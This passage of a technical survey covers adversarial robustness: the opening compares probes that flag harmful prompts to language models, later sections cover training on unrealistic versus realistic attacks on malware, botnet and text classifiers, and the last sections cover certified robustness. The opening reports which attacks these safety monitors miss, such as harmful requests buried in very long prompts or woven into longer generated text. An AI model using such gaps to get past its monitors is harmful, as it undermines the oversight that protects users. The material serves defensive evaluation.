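They trained most of the probes on short prompts and then tested them on other kinds, including prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens. Averaging a probe's scores over the whole text fails on these long prompts. If a 100-token harmful request scores 5 per token and 899,900 tokens of ordinary code score −1 each, the average is −0.9993, almost the same as the −1 the code would get alone.

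Taking the highest score in the text finds the request, but a long harmless prompt also has many more chances to produce one high score by accident. One probe of this kind flagged 82% of long ordinary prompts. The design that Kramár and colleagues selected is a compromise. It takes a weighted average within every window of ten tokens and uses the highest of these averages:

$$f = \max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j}$$

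Here $v_j$ is the score of token $j$, and $a_j$ is a learned weight for how much that token matters. An attention probe uses the same kind of learned weights but averages over the whole prompt. The table gives the share of harmful prompts that each classifier missed. Its last row shows Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model prompted to act as a classifier.

| Classifier | Short attacks | Long prompts | Multi-turn conversations | Known jailbreaks | Generated red-teaming attacks | False positives on ordinary prompts, short / long |
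|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 47.6% | 1.05% / 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% | 0.3% / 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 3.3% | 35.5% | 0.6% / 1.2% |
| Selected probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 0.7% / 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 0.3% / 0.7% |

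The design change almost solves the problem of long prompts. Training on long prompts works about as well, but it made training 22 times more expensive. Neither helps much against the red-teaming attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro generated by working a harmful request into a longer text. The selected probe misses 42.5% of these attacks but only 2.4% of the known jailbreaks, so a developer who tested only with known jailbreaks would greatly overestimate how well it detects attacks.

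Kramár and colleagues rank classifiers by a weighted error that counts a false positive on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as a miss. The selected probe scores 2.64% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 2.04%. The weighting makes sense when attacks are rare, but the 2.64% doesn't show that the probe misses two fifths of one kind of attack.

Kramár and colleagues also tried a cascade, in which the probe handles the clear cases and passes about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its measured error is lower than that of either alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost of using Flash for everything. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving is much more certain than the gain in accuracy. They also report that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

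Their results on long prompts are also relevant to Anthropic's probe. Cunningham and colleagues analysed it on about 7,000 exchanges from red teamers whose work was not in the training data, which separates test data from training data better than many such tests do. The probe's running average should be diluted less than an average over the whole text. But they cut every exchange to at most 20,000 tokens, so the analysis couldn't show how often the probe raises false alarms over hundreds of thousands of tokens.

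## Whether unrealistic synthetic attacks protect against real ones

Anyone can paste a generated jailbreak into a chatbot, but many generated attacks on malware scanners and fraud scorers are only changed feature vectors. These may not correspond to any working program, valid network flow or consistent loan application. They take far less computation to produce than realistic attacks, so it matters whether training on them protects well enough against real ones.

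### Attacks that could not exist

Domain constraints are the rules a vector must satisfy to describe something an attacker could really submit and would want to. These invented examples break the main kinds:

| Constraint | Original | Attacked version | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immutable field | Loan applicant whose account is 1 year old | Account age of 6 years | The bank records the age itself |
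| Relation between fields | 10 connections, 200 bytes per connection, 2,000 bytes in total | The same, with 1,500 bytes in total | 10 times 200 is still 2,000 |
| Preserved function | Spyware that calls a function for sending data | The same program without that function | It may run, but it no longer steals anything |

Real tables can have hundreds of these rules. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024), a robustness benchmark for neural networks that classify tables, lists 360 for botnet traffic, which comes from computers that an attacker controls remotely. One of its rules for web addresses is that the hostname can't be longer than the whole address.

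PGD normally ignores such rules. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) checked PGD's output against the known constraints for botnet traffic and Windows malware, and none of it passed. Passing wouldn't have proved the attacks realistic, because a vector can satisfy every written rule and still match no real program.

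### What realistic attacks cost

Dyrmishi and colleagues also timed the attacks. PGD took 0.002 seconds to produce a malware example. AIMED, which alters the program file itself and runs it on an isolated machine to check that it still works, took 45.3 seconds, or 22,650 times as long. For botnets, the realistic attacks were about eight times slower than the unrealistic one, and for text they were four to five times slower.

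For malware, AIMED attacks are too slow for ordinary adversarial training on a single machine. One attack on each of the roughly 6,150 malicious training files would take more than three days, and the developer would need new attacks on every pass through the data. Someone, usually an expert in the subject, also has to write the attack first.

### The superset argument

The argument for cheap attacks is that they include the real ones. Let $R(x)$ be the versions of $x$ that an attacker could really produce. If $R(x)$ lies inside the perturbation set $S(x)$, then

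$$\max_{x' \in R(x)} J(\theta, x', y) \;\le\; \max_{x' \in S(x)} J(\theta, x', y)$$

so a low worst-case loss over $S(x)$ guarantees a low loss on every real attack. Pierazzi and colleagues prove a related theorem: a problem-space attack can exist only if some feature-space attack within the feature constraints exists. The converse fails because of the inverse feature-mapping problem.

The linear fraud scorer, $2x_1 - x_2 - 0.5$, illustrates two objections. Suppose the thief can't change $x_2$. With a budget of 0.3, the thief can lower the score of the fraud at (0.9, 0.5) only from 0.8 to 0.2, so the bank still blocks it. PGD that also changes $x_2$ lowers the score to −0.1. A developer who dropped $x_2$ from the scorer in response would block some genuine payments to stop an attack that nobody can carry out.

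The other objection is that $S(x)$ may leave out real attacks. If the thief can lower $x_1$ by 0.5, the original scorer gives the fraud a score of −0.2 and the payment goes through. Training with a budget of 0.2 on both fields would never include that change. The inequality doesn't apply in this case because it requires $S(x)$ to contain the real attack.

### Text, botnets and malware

Dyrmishi and colleagues trained models on cheap attacks and on realistic ones, using equal numbers of each, and tested both against realistic attacks.

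For text, the unrealistic attack was DeepWordBug, which changes characters, for example turning "poorly executed comedy" into "pKorly executed comedy". A spelling corrector filtered out 87.4% of its successful attacks. The realistic attacks, TextFooler and PWWS, replace words with synonyms, and the corrector filtered out only 7.3% of TextFooler's successful attacks. The model was DistilBERT, a small language model, trained for one pass on clean text and four on attacks.

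| Dataset | Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | Against TextFooler | Against PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | None | 83.7% | 5.5% | 12.2% |
| | DeepWordBug | 83.4% | 9.3% | 19.6% |
| | TextFooler | 80.5% | 17.7% | 27.5% |
| Offensive tweets | None | 81.0% | 11.6% | 18.5% |
| | DeepWordBug | 77.1% | 19.2% | 28.0% |
| | TextFooler | 78.5% | 43.2% | 45.0% |
| News topics | None | 89.6% | 16.1% | 32.4% |
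| | DeepWordBug | 89.8% | 17.3% | 39.9% |
| | TextFooler | 89.9% | 26.1% | 45.7% |

Training on the low-compute attack gave between 12% and 56% of the improvement that training on TextFooler gave. The PWWS column is the better evidence. Neither model had trained on PWWS, so TextFooler's advantage there can't come only from testing a model on the attack it was trained on.

The botnet experiments used PGD as the attack that takes little compute and FENCE as the realistic one. FENCE is a gradient attack that updates related traffic features together so that they stay consistent. Both generated new adversarial examples throughout training. The table gives robust accuracy against FENCE and AUC on unattacked traffic, where an AUC of 0.5 is chance.

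| Botnet | Robust accuracy: ordinary | PGD | FENCE | AUC: ordinary | PGD | FENCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neris | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.975 | 0.973 | 0.966 |
| Rbot | 84.9% | 100% | 100% | 0.635 | 0.635 | 0.596 |
| Virut | 70.8% | 100% | 100% | 0.800 | 0.788 | 0.719 |

Here, training on the unrealistic attack, which takes less compute, protected just as well and did less harm to ordinary performance. The Neris result is the most impressive. The Rbot detector performed poorly even without an attack, so its 100% robustness is worth little. The test also included only one realistic attack, FENCE.

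The malware detector was a random forest using 24,222 features of Windows programs. Besides PGD, Dyrmishi and colleagues tried MoEvA2, a genetic search over feature vectors, with and without domain constraints. They made attacks from 1,500 malware files and retrained the forest once on each set of attacks.

| Attacks added to the training data | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy against AIMED |
|---|---|---|
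| None | 90.6% | 76.3% |
| PGD | 90.6% | 76.8% |
| MoEvA2 with constraints | 90.6% | 75.8% |
| MoEvA2 without constraints | 90.7% | 75.4% |
| AIMED | 91.2% | 95.2% |

None of the unrealistic attacks made a useful difference, even the one that satisfied every written constraint. Using more of them didn't help either. Robust accuracy stayed flat when the number of unrealistic malware attacks rose from 1,500 to 6,000, and four times as much training with DeepWordBug never matched TextFooler's results.

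The three cases differ in method as well as subject. The malware detector was retrained once on stored attacks, which is generally a weak method. It was also a random forest, which has no gradient, so the PGD attacks were computed on a separate neural network. AIMED's examples helped under the same retraining procedure, so the procedure can't be the whole explanation. The PGD attacks may have been unusually poor training data because they were computed on a substitute.

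### Why the results differed

Dyrmishi and colleagues compared the attacks in two ways. Cosine similarity measures whether the cheap and realistic attacks move an input in the same direction. "Aggressiveness" measures how far an attack moves it:

$$\text{aggressiveness} = \frac{D(x, x')}{D(x, x^{nn})}$$

$D$ is the Euclidean distance, and $x^{nn}$ is the nearest original example that the model correctly places in the class the attacker wants. A value of 0.5 means that the attack moved the input by half its original distance from that example.

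| Case | Cosine similarity | Aggressiveness: cheap | Aggressiveness: realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Offensive tweets | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Neris | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| Rbot | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Virut | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Malware (PGD) | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 |

They conclude that unrealistic attacks help when they change the same features as realistic ones, in a similar direction and with similar aggressiveness. This fits the malware failure well, since AIMED changed many features that record which system functions a program imports, while MoEvA2 concentrated on byte frequencies. AIMED's average of 42.26 needs some caution, though, because the paper probably swapped the two standard deviations. It gives 629 for MoEvA2, whose mean is 0.02, and 0 for AIMED. If they were swapped, a few extreme files may account for most of AIMED's average.

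Direction and aggressiveness don't explain why training on unrealistic attacks worked better for botnet detection than for text. The unrealistic text attacks matched the realistic ones about as well in direction and better in aggressiveness, yet gave only partial protection. Coverage and the features involved seem to matter more. TextFooler's attacks on positive film reviews were 72% more spread out than DeepWordBug's in the model's internal representation. FENCE, by contrast, made large changes to only two features. One of them, the number of bytes sent from port 443, was also the feature that PGD changed most, so PGD training covered the main weakness. *REPLICANT*'s results with diverse malware attacks also suggest that coverage matters.

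These results give less support to the worry that training on impossible attacks uses up a model's capacity. Clean accuracy fell by 4 points on offensive tweets after training on DeepWordBug, but barely changed in most other cases. The usual problem with training on unrealistic attacks was that it didn't protect against realistic ones.

### Android apps and raw bytes

Pierazzi and colleagues found a case where hardening did have a major drawback. They inserted code from harmless Android apps into malware, behind a condition that is always false but hard for code analysis to recognise as false. The malware works as before because the added code never runs, but the detector still reads that code's features.

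The attack targeted DREBIN, a linear classifier that looks for features such as permissions and web addresses, and Sec-SVM, a hardened version that spreads its weights more evenly. Sec-SVM forces an attacker to change more features, so it appears more robust when robustness is measured by counting those changes. In practice, the attacker only had to insert more code. Every app the attack managed to build evaded both detectors, usually in under 100 seconds per app. This 100% success rate excludes apps on which the code-analysis software failed.

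Before any attack, DREBIN caught 5,330 of the 5,952 malware samples in the test set and Sec-SVM, the hardened detector, caught 4,108. Sec-SVM missed another fifth of the samples and still didn't stop this attack. It doesn't use adversarial training, but it is a good example of a defence built to resist changes in feature space.

Pierazzi and colleagues consider monotonic classifiers, whose scores never fall when someone adds features, more promising. But on Windows malware, these classifiers reduced the detection rate by 13% on average and caused many false alarms.

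Some malware classifiers read a program's raw bytes instead of a list of features, so an attack used in training has to produce an actual file. *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers* (Lucas, Pai and colleagues, 2023) found that training on some kinds of attack can improve robustness to others. *Securing Safety-Critical Machine Learning Algorithms* (CPS-VO, 2023), a report on the same project, adds that ordinary data augmentation didn't stop the best attacks, but a generic gradient-guided method borrowed from other fields did help. Training on lower-effort versions of the attack the classifier would face also helped in most cases. The best result cut one attack's success rate from 90% to 5%.

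Lower-effort versions of the attacks are a sensible compromise, because they presumably save computation while still making the right kinds of change. Leaving attacks out of training altogether seems to weaken the defense too much. *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months*, a follow-up by most of the same researchers, notes that an earlier fast method without adversarial examples was far less effective.

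### Testing with impossible attacks

Unrealistic attacks can also mislead a developer who uses them only for testing. TabularBench covers credit scoring, botnets, malware, phishing and survival in intensive care, but not payment fraud. Its main attack combines a gradient search with a genetic search, both designed to satisfy the constraints. An attack that produces an invalid row counts as a failure.

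These are some of the results for three neural network designs. Each figure is the share of the critical class, such as phishing addresses, that the model classifies correctly.

| Model | Training | No attack | Attack that ignores constraints | Attack that respects them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, TabTransformer | Ordinary | 69.5% | 69.5% | 7.9% |
| | Adversarial | 73.9% | 73.9% | 70.3% |
| Credit, VIME | Ordinary | 67.0% | 67.0% | 2.4% |
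| | Adversarial | 65.5% | 65.5% | 10.4% |
| Phishing, RLN | Ordinary | 94.4% | 90.1% | 10.8% |
| | Adversarial | 95.2% | 56.6% | 56.2% |

The attack that ignores constraints had no effect on the credit models, probably because it produced almost no valid applications. On phishing, it wrongly ranks the RLN model as less robust with adversarial training than without it. Adversarial training lowered the model's robustness to this attack from 90.1% to 56.6%, but raised its robustness to valid attacks from 10.8% to 56.2%.

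Looking only at the critical class can hide a high false-positive rate. Another adversarially trained phishing model, TabNet, kept 91.8% accuracy under the constrained attack, but its overall accuracy on unattacked addresses was only 70% because it flagged about 59% of the legitimate ones as phishing.

Simonetto and colleagues also call all their malware models completely robust, because the constrained attack left at least 92% of the malware correctly classified. Dyrmishi and colleagues' results make this doubtful, since AIMED fooled a random forest on about a quarter of the malware from the same collection with changes that a constrained search over features had missed. The neural networks might resist AIMED better, but testing them with a feature-space attack can't show whether they do.

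Unrealistic rows can be useful in training. Simonetto and colleagues tried adding synthetic rows from five generative models, and from a simple method that mixes half the fields of two real rows in the same class. Mixing two loan applications this way can easily produce an inconsistent one. But with adversarial training, the method gave the best robustness in 7 of 20 combinations of dataset and model, more often than any generative model.

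### Choosing attacks for a particular system

A developer can test whether unrealistic attacks are enough by making a small number of realistic ones, keeping them out of the training data, and measuring how much training on unrealistic attacks improves accuracy on them. Generating 200 realistic examples with AIMED would take about two and a half hours. If accuracy doesn't improve, that is a good reason to change the attack before buying more computing time. Dyrmishi and colleagues go further and argue that unrealistic attacks that don't help on a small scale never will, but they tested only a fourfold increase, which is too little to support that claim.

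The developer can also use the realistic examples to adjust the synthetic attack. If they change fields that PGD leaves alone, or change fields by more than the budget allows, the developer can alter the perturbation set. If PGD uses its budget on impossible changes, the developer can hold immutable fields fixed and recalculate the fields that depend on others.

This should be much easier for a bank than for an antivirus company. The bank already has the software that turns payments into features, so it can alter the amount or time of a past payment and recompute the running totals. It doesn't need an isolated machine to check that the altered payment still works. For malware, satisfying the written constraints wasn't enough, so training probably has to include attacks that produce working files, even if they are weaker than a determined attacker's.

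## Certified robustness

All the robust accuracies so far came from running attacks, so a better attack could lower them. A certificate is a proof that, for a single input, no change smaller than a stated size, called the certified radius, alters the classifier's decision. The proof holds however the attacker finds the change, so it also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet.

The proof is short for the linear fraud scorer, $2x_1 - x_2 - 0.5$. The fraud at (0.9, 0.5) scores 0.8, and an ℓ2 change of size $r$ lowers the score by at most $2.24r$, so no change smaller than 0.8/2.24, or about 0.358, can get the payment through. Neural networks have no such simple formula, so researchers either look for bounds on the network or change how it makes decisions.

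Certified accuracy at radius $r$ is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and for which the certified radius $R(x)$ is at least $r$:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbf{1}\big[C(x_i) = y_i \text{ and } R(x_i) \ge r\big]$$

A model's true robust accuracy lies between its certified accuracy, which is a lower bound, and its accuracy under attack, which is an upper bound. Suppose a developer can certify 55 of 100 images at some radius, and the best available attack within that radius leaves 70 correctly labelled. The true robust accuracy is then between 55% and 70%. A stronger attack might cause errors on some of the 15 images that were neither certified nor misclassified, and a better proof might certify others.

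### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, certify a classifier of any design by putting its decisions to a vote. They start with a base classifier $f$ and build a smoothed classifier $g$, which returns the class that $f$ picks most often on noisy copies of the input:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \Pr\big(f(x + \sigma\eta) = c\big)$$

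Here $\eta$ is random noise from a standard normal distribution, drawn separately for every coordinate, and $\sigma$ sets its strength. If $f$ picks the top class with a probability of at least $p$, and $p$ is above one half, then $g$ returns that class for every input within an ℓ2 distance of

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

$\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point that has a fraction $p$ of the area under a standard bell curve to its left. With $\sigma = 0.5$, a probability of 0.6 gives a radius of 0.13, 0.9 gives 0.64 and 0.99 gives 1.16.

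Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

1. Run $f$ on 100 noisy copies of the input and note the most common class.
2. Run $f$ on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the votes for that class.
3. From the count, compute a lower bound on $p$ that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the class and the radius. Otherwise abstain.

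Suppose $\sigma = 0.5$ and all $n$ votes agree. With an error allowance of $\alpha$, the lower bound on $p$ is $\alpha^{1/n}$, because a smaller $p$ would produce $n$ agreeing votes with probability less than $\alpha$. For 1,000 votes and $\alpha = 0.001$, the bound is about 0.9931 and the radius is 0.5 × 2.46, or about 1.23. For 100,000 votes, the bound is about 0.99993 and the radius is about 1.91. A hundred times more computation therefore makes the radius only 55% larger. Even if $f$ gives the same answer everywhere, 100,000 votes cannot certify a radius larger than about 1.91 at this noise level.

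### Why the formula holds

The proof for two classes uses the fact that when an attacker moves $x$ by $\delta$, all its noisy copies move by $\delta$ too. We know only that $f$ gives the top class on at least a share $p$ of the original copies. The proof therefore considers the worst case, which is the classifier with that share whose share would fall the most after the move.

By an argument similar to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result on statistical tests, the worst case is a classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$. Measured along $\delta$, the original cloud is a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the boundary is $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from its centre. The attacker moves the centre towards the boundary by $\|\delta\|_2$, so the top class keeps a share of

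$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big)$$

The top class is guaranteed more than half of the votes exactly when $\|\delta\|_2$ is less than $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$. With $p = 0.9$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, a change of size 0.3 leaves the top class at least 75% of the votes, and a change of size 0.64 could reduce its share to 50%.

The worst-case classifier could really exist, so nobody can certify a larger ℓ2 radius from the vote share alone. For the linear fraud scorer, the formula gives the exact answer. Noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ leaves about 76.3% of the noisy copies of the fraud above the blocking threshold, and $0.5 \times \Phi^{-1}(0.763)$ is 0.358 again. A neural network's boundary usually isn't flat, so its smoothed version may be robust to larger changes than the certificate covers.

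### The cost in accuracy and computation

The noise is much larger than the changes it protects against, and an ordinary network does badly on images with that much noise, so Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifiers on noisy images. On ImageNet, they certified 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5, with 67% clean accuracy. At a radius of 3, they certified 12%, using a classifier with more noise and 44% clean accuracy.

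Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds on a 2018 graphics card. Predicting a label needs fewer votes and took 0.15 seconds with 100, but the system then abstained on 12% of images, compared with 1% when it used 10,000 votes. An attacker can also cause abstentions, because a change slightly smaller than $R$ can leave the vote nearly tied. The certificate still holds in that case, but the system gives no answer. A bank using this method would have to decide what to do with a payment when the scorer abstains.

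Adversarial training can make the votes more one-sided. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, attack the smoothed classifier by averaging the base network's probability for the correct class over $m$ noisy copies:

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_2 \le \epsilon}\; -\log\Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} F(x' + \sigma\eta_i)_y\Big)$$

PGD finds $x'$, and the base classifier trains on noisy copies of it. At a radius of 0.5, this raised certified accuracy from 49% to 56% on ImageNet and from 43% to 58% on CIFAR-10. The proof still depends only on the vote, not on PGD. Standard adversarial training of the base classifier gave noticeably lower certified accuracy, because it prepares the network for attacks on clean images and not for noise.

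### Using a diffusion model to remove the noise

*Denoised Smoothing* (2020) puts a specially trained denoiser in front of an existing classifier, so a developer doesn't have to retrain a large classifier for every noise level. The theorem assumes nothing about $f$, so it also applies when $f$ is the denoiser and classifier together.

Diffusion models already know how to remove normally distributed noise. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used one as the denoiser, without any further training. At step $t$ of the diffusion process, a noised image is $\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\eta$, where $\alpha_t$ falls as the noise increases. Each vote then goes as follows:

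1. Find the step at which $(1-\alpha_t)/\alpha_t = \sigma^2$. For $\sigma = 0.5$ on the diffusion model's pixel scale, this is the step where $\alpha_t = 0.8$.
2. Add noise of strength $\sigma$ to the image and multiply the result by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$.
3. Run the diffusion model once to estimate the clean image.
4. Classify the estimate.

They run the model only once because generating the image over many steps gave sharper pictures with invented details, and sometimes a different object. These are their certified accuracies on 1,000 ImageNet images, with 10,000 votes for each:

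| Noise $\sigma$ | Clean | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

The zeros occur because the number of votes limits the radius that can be certified. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and an error allowance of 0.1%, even 10,000 unanimous votes certify a radius of only 0.80.

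The 71.1% certified at a radius of 0.5 was a large improvement on the best earlier method, which certified 57%. At a radius of 3, though, an earlier method did better, certifying 23.4%. Carlini and colleagues think this is because the diffusion model invents content when the noise is very strong.

Part of the improvement comes from the classifier, which was trained on additional images. On CIFAR-10, a network trained only on that dataset reached 55.7% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5, below the best earlier result without extra data, 60.4%. Fine-tuning on denoised images raised this to 63.8%, so the method works without outside data but needed extra training to beat the earlier result.

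### The mismatch and the 2025 remedy

Fine-tuning helps because a denoised image isn't quite a clean one. If the model predicts the noise as $\hat\eta$ when it was really $\eta$, the classifier receives

$$\hat x = x + \sigma(\eta - \hat\eta)$$

If the noise on one pixel was 1.2 and the model predicts 1.0, then with $\sigma = 0.5$ the denoised pixel is off by 0.1. Clean training images don't contain such errors. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) calls this mismatch a covariate shift, meaning that the classifier's inputs in use differ from its training inputs. The shift doesn't invalidate the certificate, but it reduces the votes for the winning class and so shrinks the certified radius.

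Carlini and colleagues fine-tuned the classifier on images that had been randomly noised and then denoised. Hedayatnia and colleagues instead draw random noise, change it by a small gradient step in the direction that raises the classifier's loss after denoising, and train the classifier on the result. This applies the inner maximisation of adversarial training to the noise rather than the image.

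| Classifier | CIFAR-10, radius 0.5 | CIFAR-10, radius 1.0 | ImageNet, radius 0.5 | ImageNet, radius 1.0 | ImageNet, radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not fine-tuned | 45.2% | 23.0% | 62% | 54% | 13% |
| Fine-tuned with random noise | 57.0% | 42.8% | 68% | 59% | 22% |
| Fine-tuned with harmful noise | 62.8% | 46.6% | 74% | 64% | 29% |

Harmful noise gives better results than random noise throughout the table, but the test sets were small. The ImageNet figures come from 100 images, so the improvement at a radius of 0.5 amounts to six images. The CIFAR-10 figures come from 500 images and a fairly small classifier. At a radius of 0.5, Carlini and colleagues' fine-tuned vision transformer certified 65.5% of the full CIFAR-10 test set, more than the new method did with the smaller network. At a radius of 1, it certified only 35.5%. The new method seems most useful at larger radii, where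 the denoiser's errors are larger.

### Choosing the noise for each input

Little noise gives high certified accuracy at small radii and none at large ones, while strong noise extends the range but lowers accuracy at small radii. The best noise level $\sigma$ differs from image to image, but a system can't simply pick one for each input. The proof compares votes on the original and altered images under the same noise, and an attacker's change might make the system pick a different level.

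Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, prove that the certificate remains valid as long as the chosen noise level stays constant within the radius. They guarantee this by smoothing the choice as well:

1. A separate network votes on noisy copies of the input to choose a noise level, such as 0.25, 0.5 or 1.0. The vote gives a radius $R_\sigma$ within which the choice can't change.
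2. The classifier votes at the chosen noise level, which gives a second radius, $R_c$.
3. The certified radius is the smaller of the two. Each vote gets half of the 0.1% error allowance.

If the choice of noise is certified up to a radius of 0.9 and the classification up to 1.4, the system certifies the smaller of the two, 0.9. The table gives certified accuracies on ImageNet. Multiscale is an earlier method that also adapts the noise to the input.

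| Method | Clean | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed $\sigma = 0.5$, not fine-tuned | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| Fixed $\sigma = 1.0$, not fine-tuned | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Multiscale, fine-tuned | 75.0% | 55.8% | 41.0% | 30.8% | 25.2% |
| Dual Randomized Smoothing, fine-tuned | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

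Sun and colleagues report relative improvements over Multiscale of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at the three middle radii, or 4.8, 7.0 and 2.8 percentage points. A fixed noise level of 0.5 did better at all three radii without fine-tuning, but it certified nothing at a radius of 2.

The CIFAR-10 results are similar. At a radius of 0.75, the dual method certified 34.2% and a fixed $\sigma$ of 0.5 certified 38.2%. At 1.75, the dual method certified 8.8%, compared with 7.3% for a fixed $\sigma$ of 1.0 and 0% for a fixed $\sigma$ of 0.5. A developer who knows the attacker's budget is probably better off with one well-chosen noise level. The dual method suits a system that has to cover a wide range of budgets, but it takes about 60% longer, at 22.6 seconds per image instead of 14.1.

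### Proofs without sampling

Deterministic methods analyse the network's calculations and have no sampling error. Exact methods determine whether any harmful change exists within the radius, usually with a solver for logical constraints or integer programs. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues wrote that no exact method had been shown to work on networks with more than about 100,000 activations. Conservative methods handle larger networks but may fail to certify a robust input.

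Interval bounds are the simplest conservative method. The developer gives each input field a range and works out the range of every unit in the network, layer by layer. For the fraud at (0.9, 0.5) with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2, $x_1$ lies between 0.7 and 1.1 and $x_2$ between 0.3 and 0.7. The score is then between 0.2 and 1.4, so the bank always blocks the payment.

The range is exact for this one-layer scorer, but it becomes too wide in deeper networks. Suppose two units both equal the same input, which lies between 0 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −1 to 1 because it treats the units as unrelated.

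Linear bounds keep the relation by enclosing each unit between two linear functions of the input, so the two units in the example correctly cancel. The bounds become loose at the network's nonlinear units. A common type, the ReLU, outputs its input $z$ if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. If $z$ can be anywhere from −1 to 1, the output lies between 0 and $(z+1)/2$, and the gap between these two lines adds slack that can build up over many layers.

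Developers can train a network to keep its bounds tight, but this restricts what the network can learn. Cohen and colleagues compared smoothing with a leading method of this kind on CIFAR-10. Smoothing certified more images at all but the smallest radii, even when both methods used the same small architecture.

### Lipschitz-bounded networks

Another approach limits how fast the network's output can change. A function has a Lipschitz constant of at most $K$ if moving the input by a distance $r$ never moves the output by more than $Kr$. For a two-class scorer $f$ whose sign gives the decision, the certified radius is

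$$R = \frac{|f(x)|}{K}$$

The linear fraud scorer has a constant of 2.24, which gives 0.358 once more. With several classes, the developer takes the smallest radius over all the competing classes:

$$R = \min_{j \ne y} \frac{f_y(x) - f_j(x)}{K_j}$$

Here $y$ is the predicted class, and $K_j$ bounds how fast its lead over class $j$ can change. If the whole network has a Lipschitz constant of 1, every $K_j$ is at most the square root of 2. A lead of 0.8 over the next-highest class then certifies a radius of about 0.57.

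Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants gives an upper bound on the constant of the whole network, but the bound is often very loose. Thirty-two layers with a constant of 1.1 each give a bound of about 21, which makes the certified radius 21 times smaller than if each constant were 1. Researchers therefore build layers from orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without changing distances. Keeping the matrices orthogonal during training has taken a lot of computation, which has kept these networks fairly small.

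Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, greatly reduced the computation this takes. Their training steps use a short approximation to move from one orthogonal matrix to another, and they correct the accumulated error once per pass through the data. They also replaced convolutions, the usual way of combining neighbouring pixels. They prove that if images wrap around at the edges, a single-channel convolution preserves all distances only if it shifts the image, with or without flipping its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one position in each direction and mixes them with orthogonal matrices.

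On CIFAR-10, with diffusion-generated images added to the training data, a LipNeXt network with 512 million parameters reached 92.7% clean accuracy. It certified 81.7% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 (about 0.14) and 55.8% at 108/255 (about 0.42). On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained a separate network for each radius:

| Network | Parameters | Radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
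|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 1 | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| BRONet, with generated images | 86 million | 36/255 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |

The improvement at a radius of 1 is substantial, though LipNeXt is about 40 times larger than the network it outperformed. At the smaller radius, LipNeXt is only half a point better than BRONet, which is far smaller but was trained with generated images. Certified accuracy was still rising with size in most of the LipNeXt scaling experiments, so larger networks may do better.

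### Comparing the methods

| Method | Computation for one certificate | Guarantee | Tightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact solvers | Impractical for large networks | Certain | Exact |
| Interval and linear bounds | Low for intervals, higher for tighter bounds | Certain | Often loose in deep networks |
| Lipschitz-bounded networks | About one run of the network | Certain | Good if the layers nearly preserve distances |
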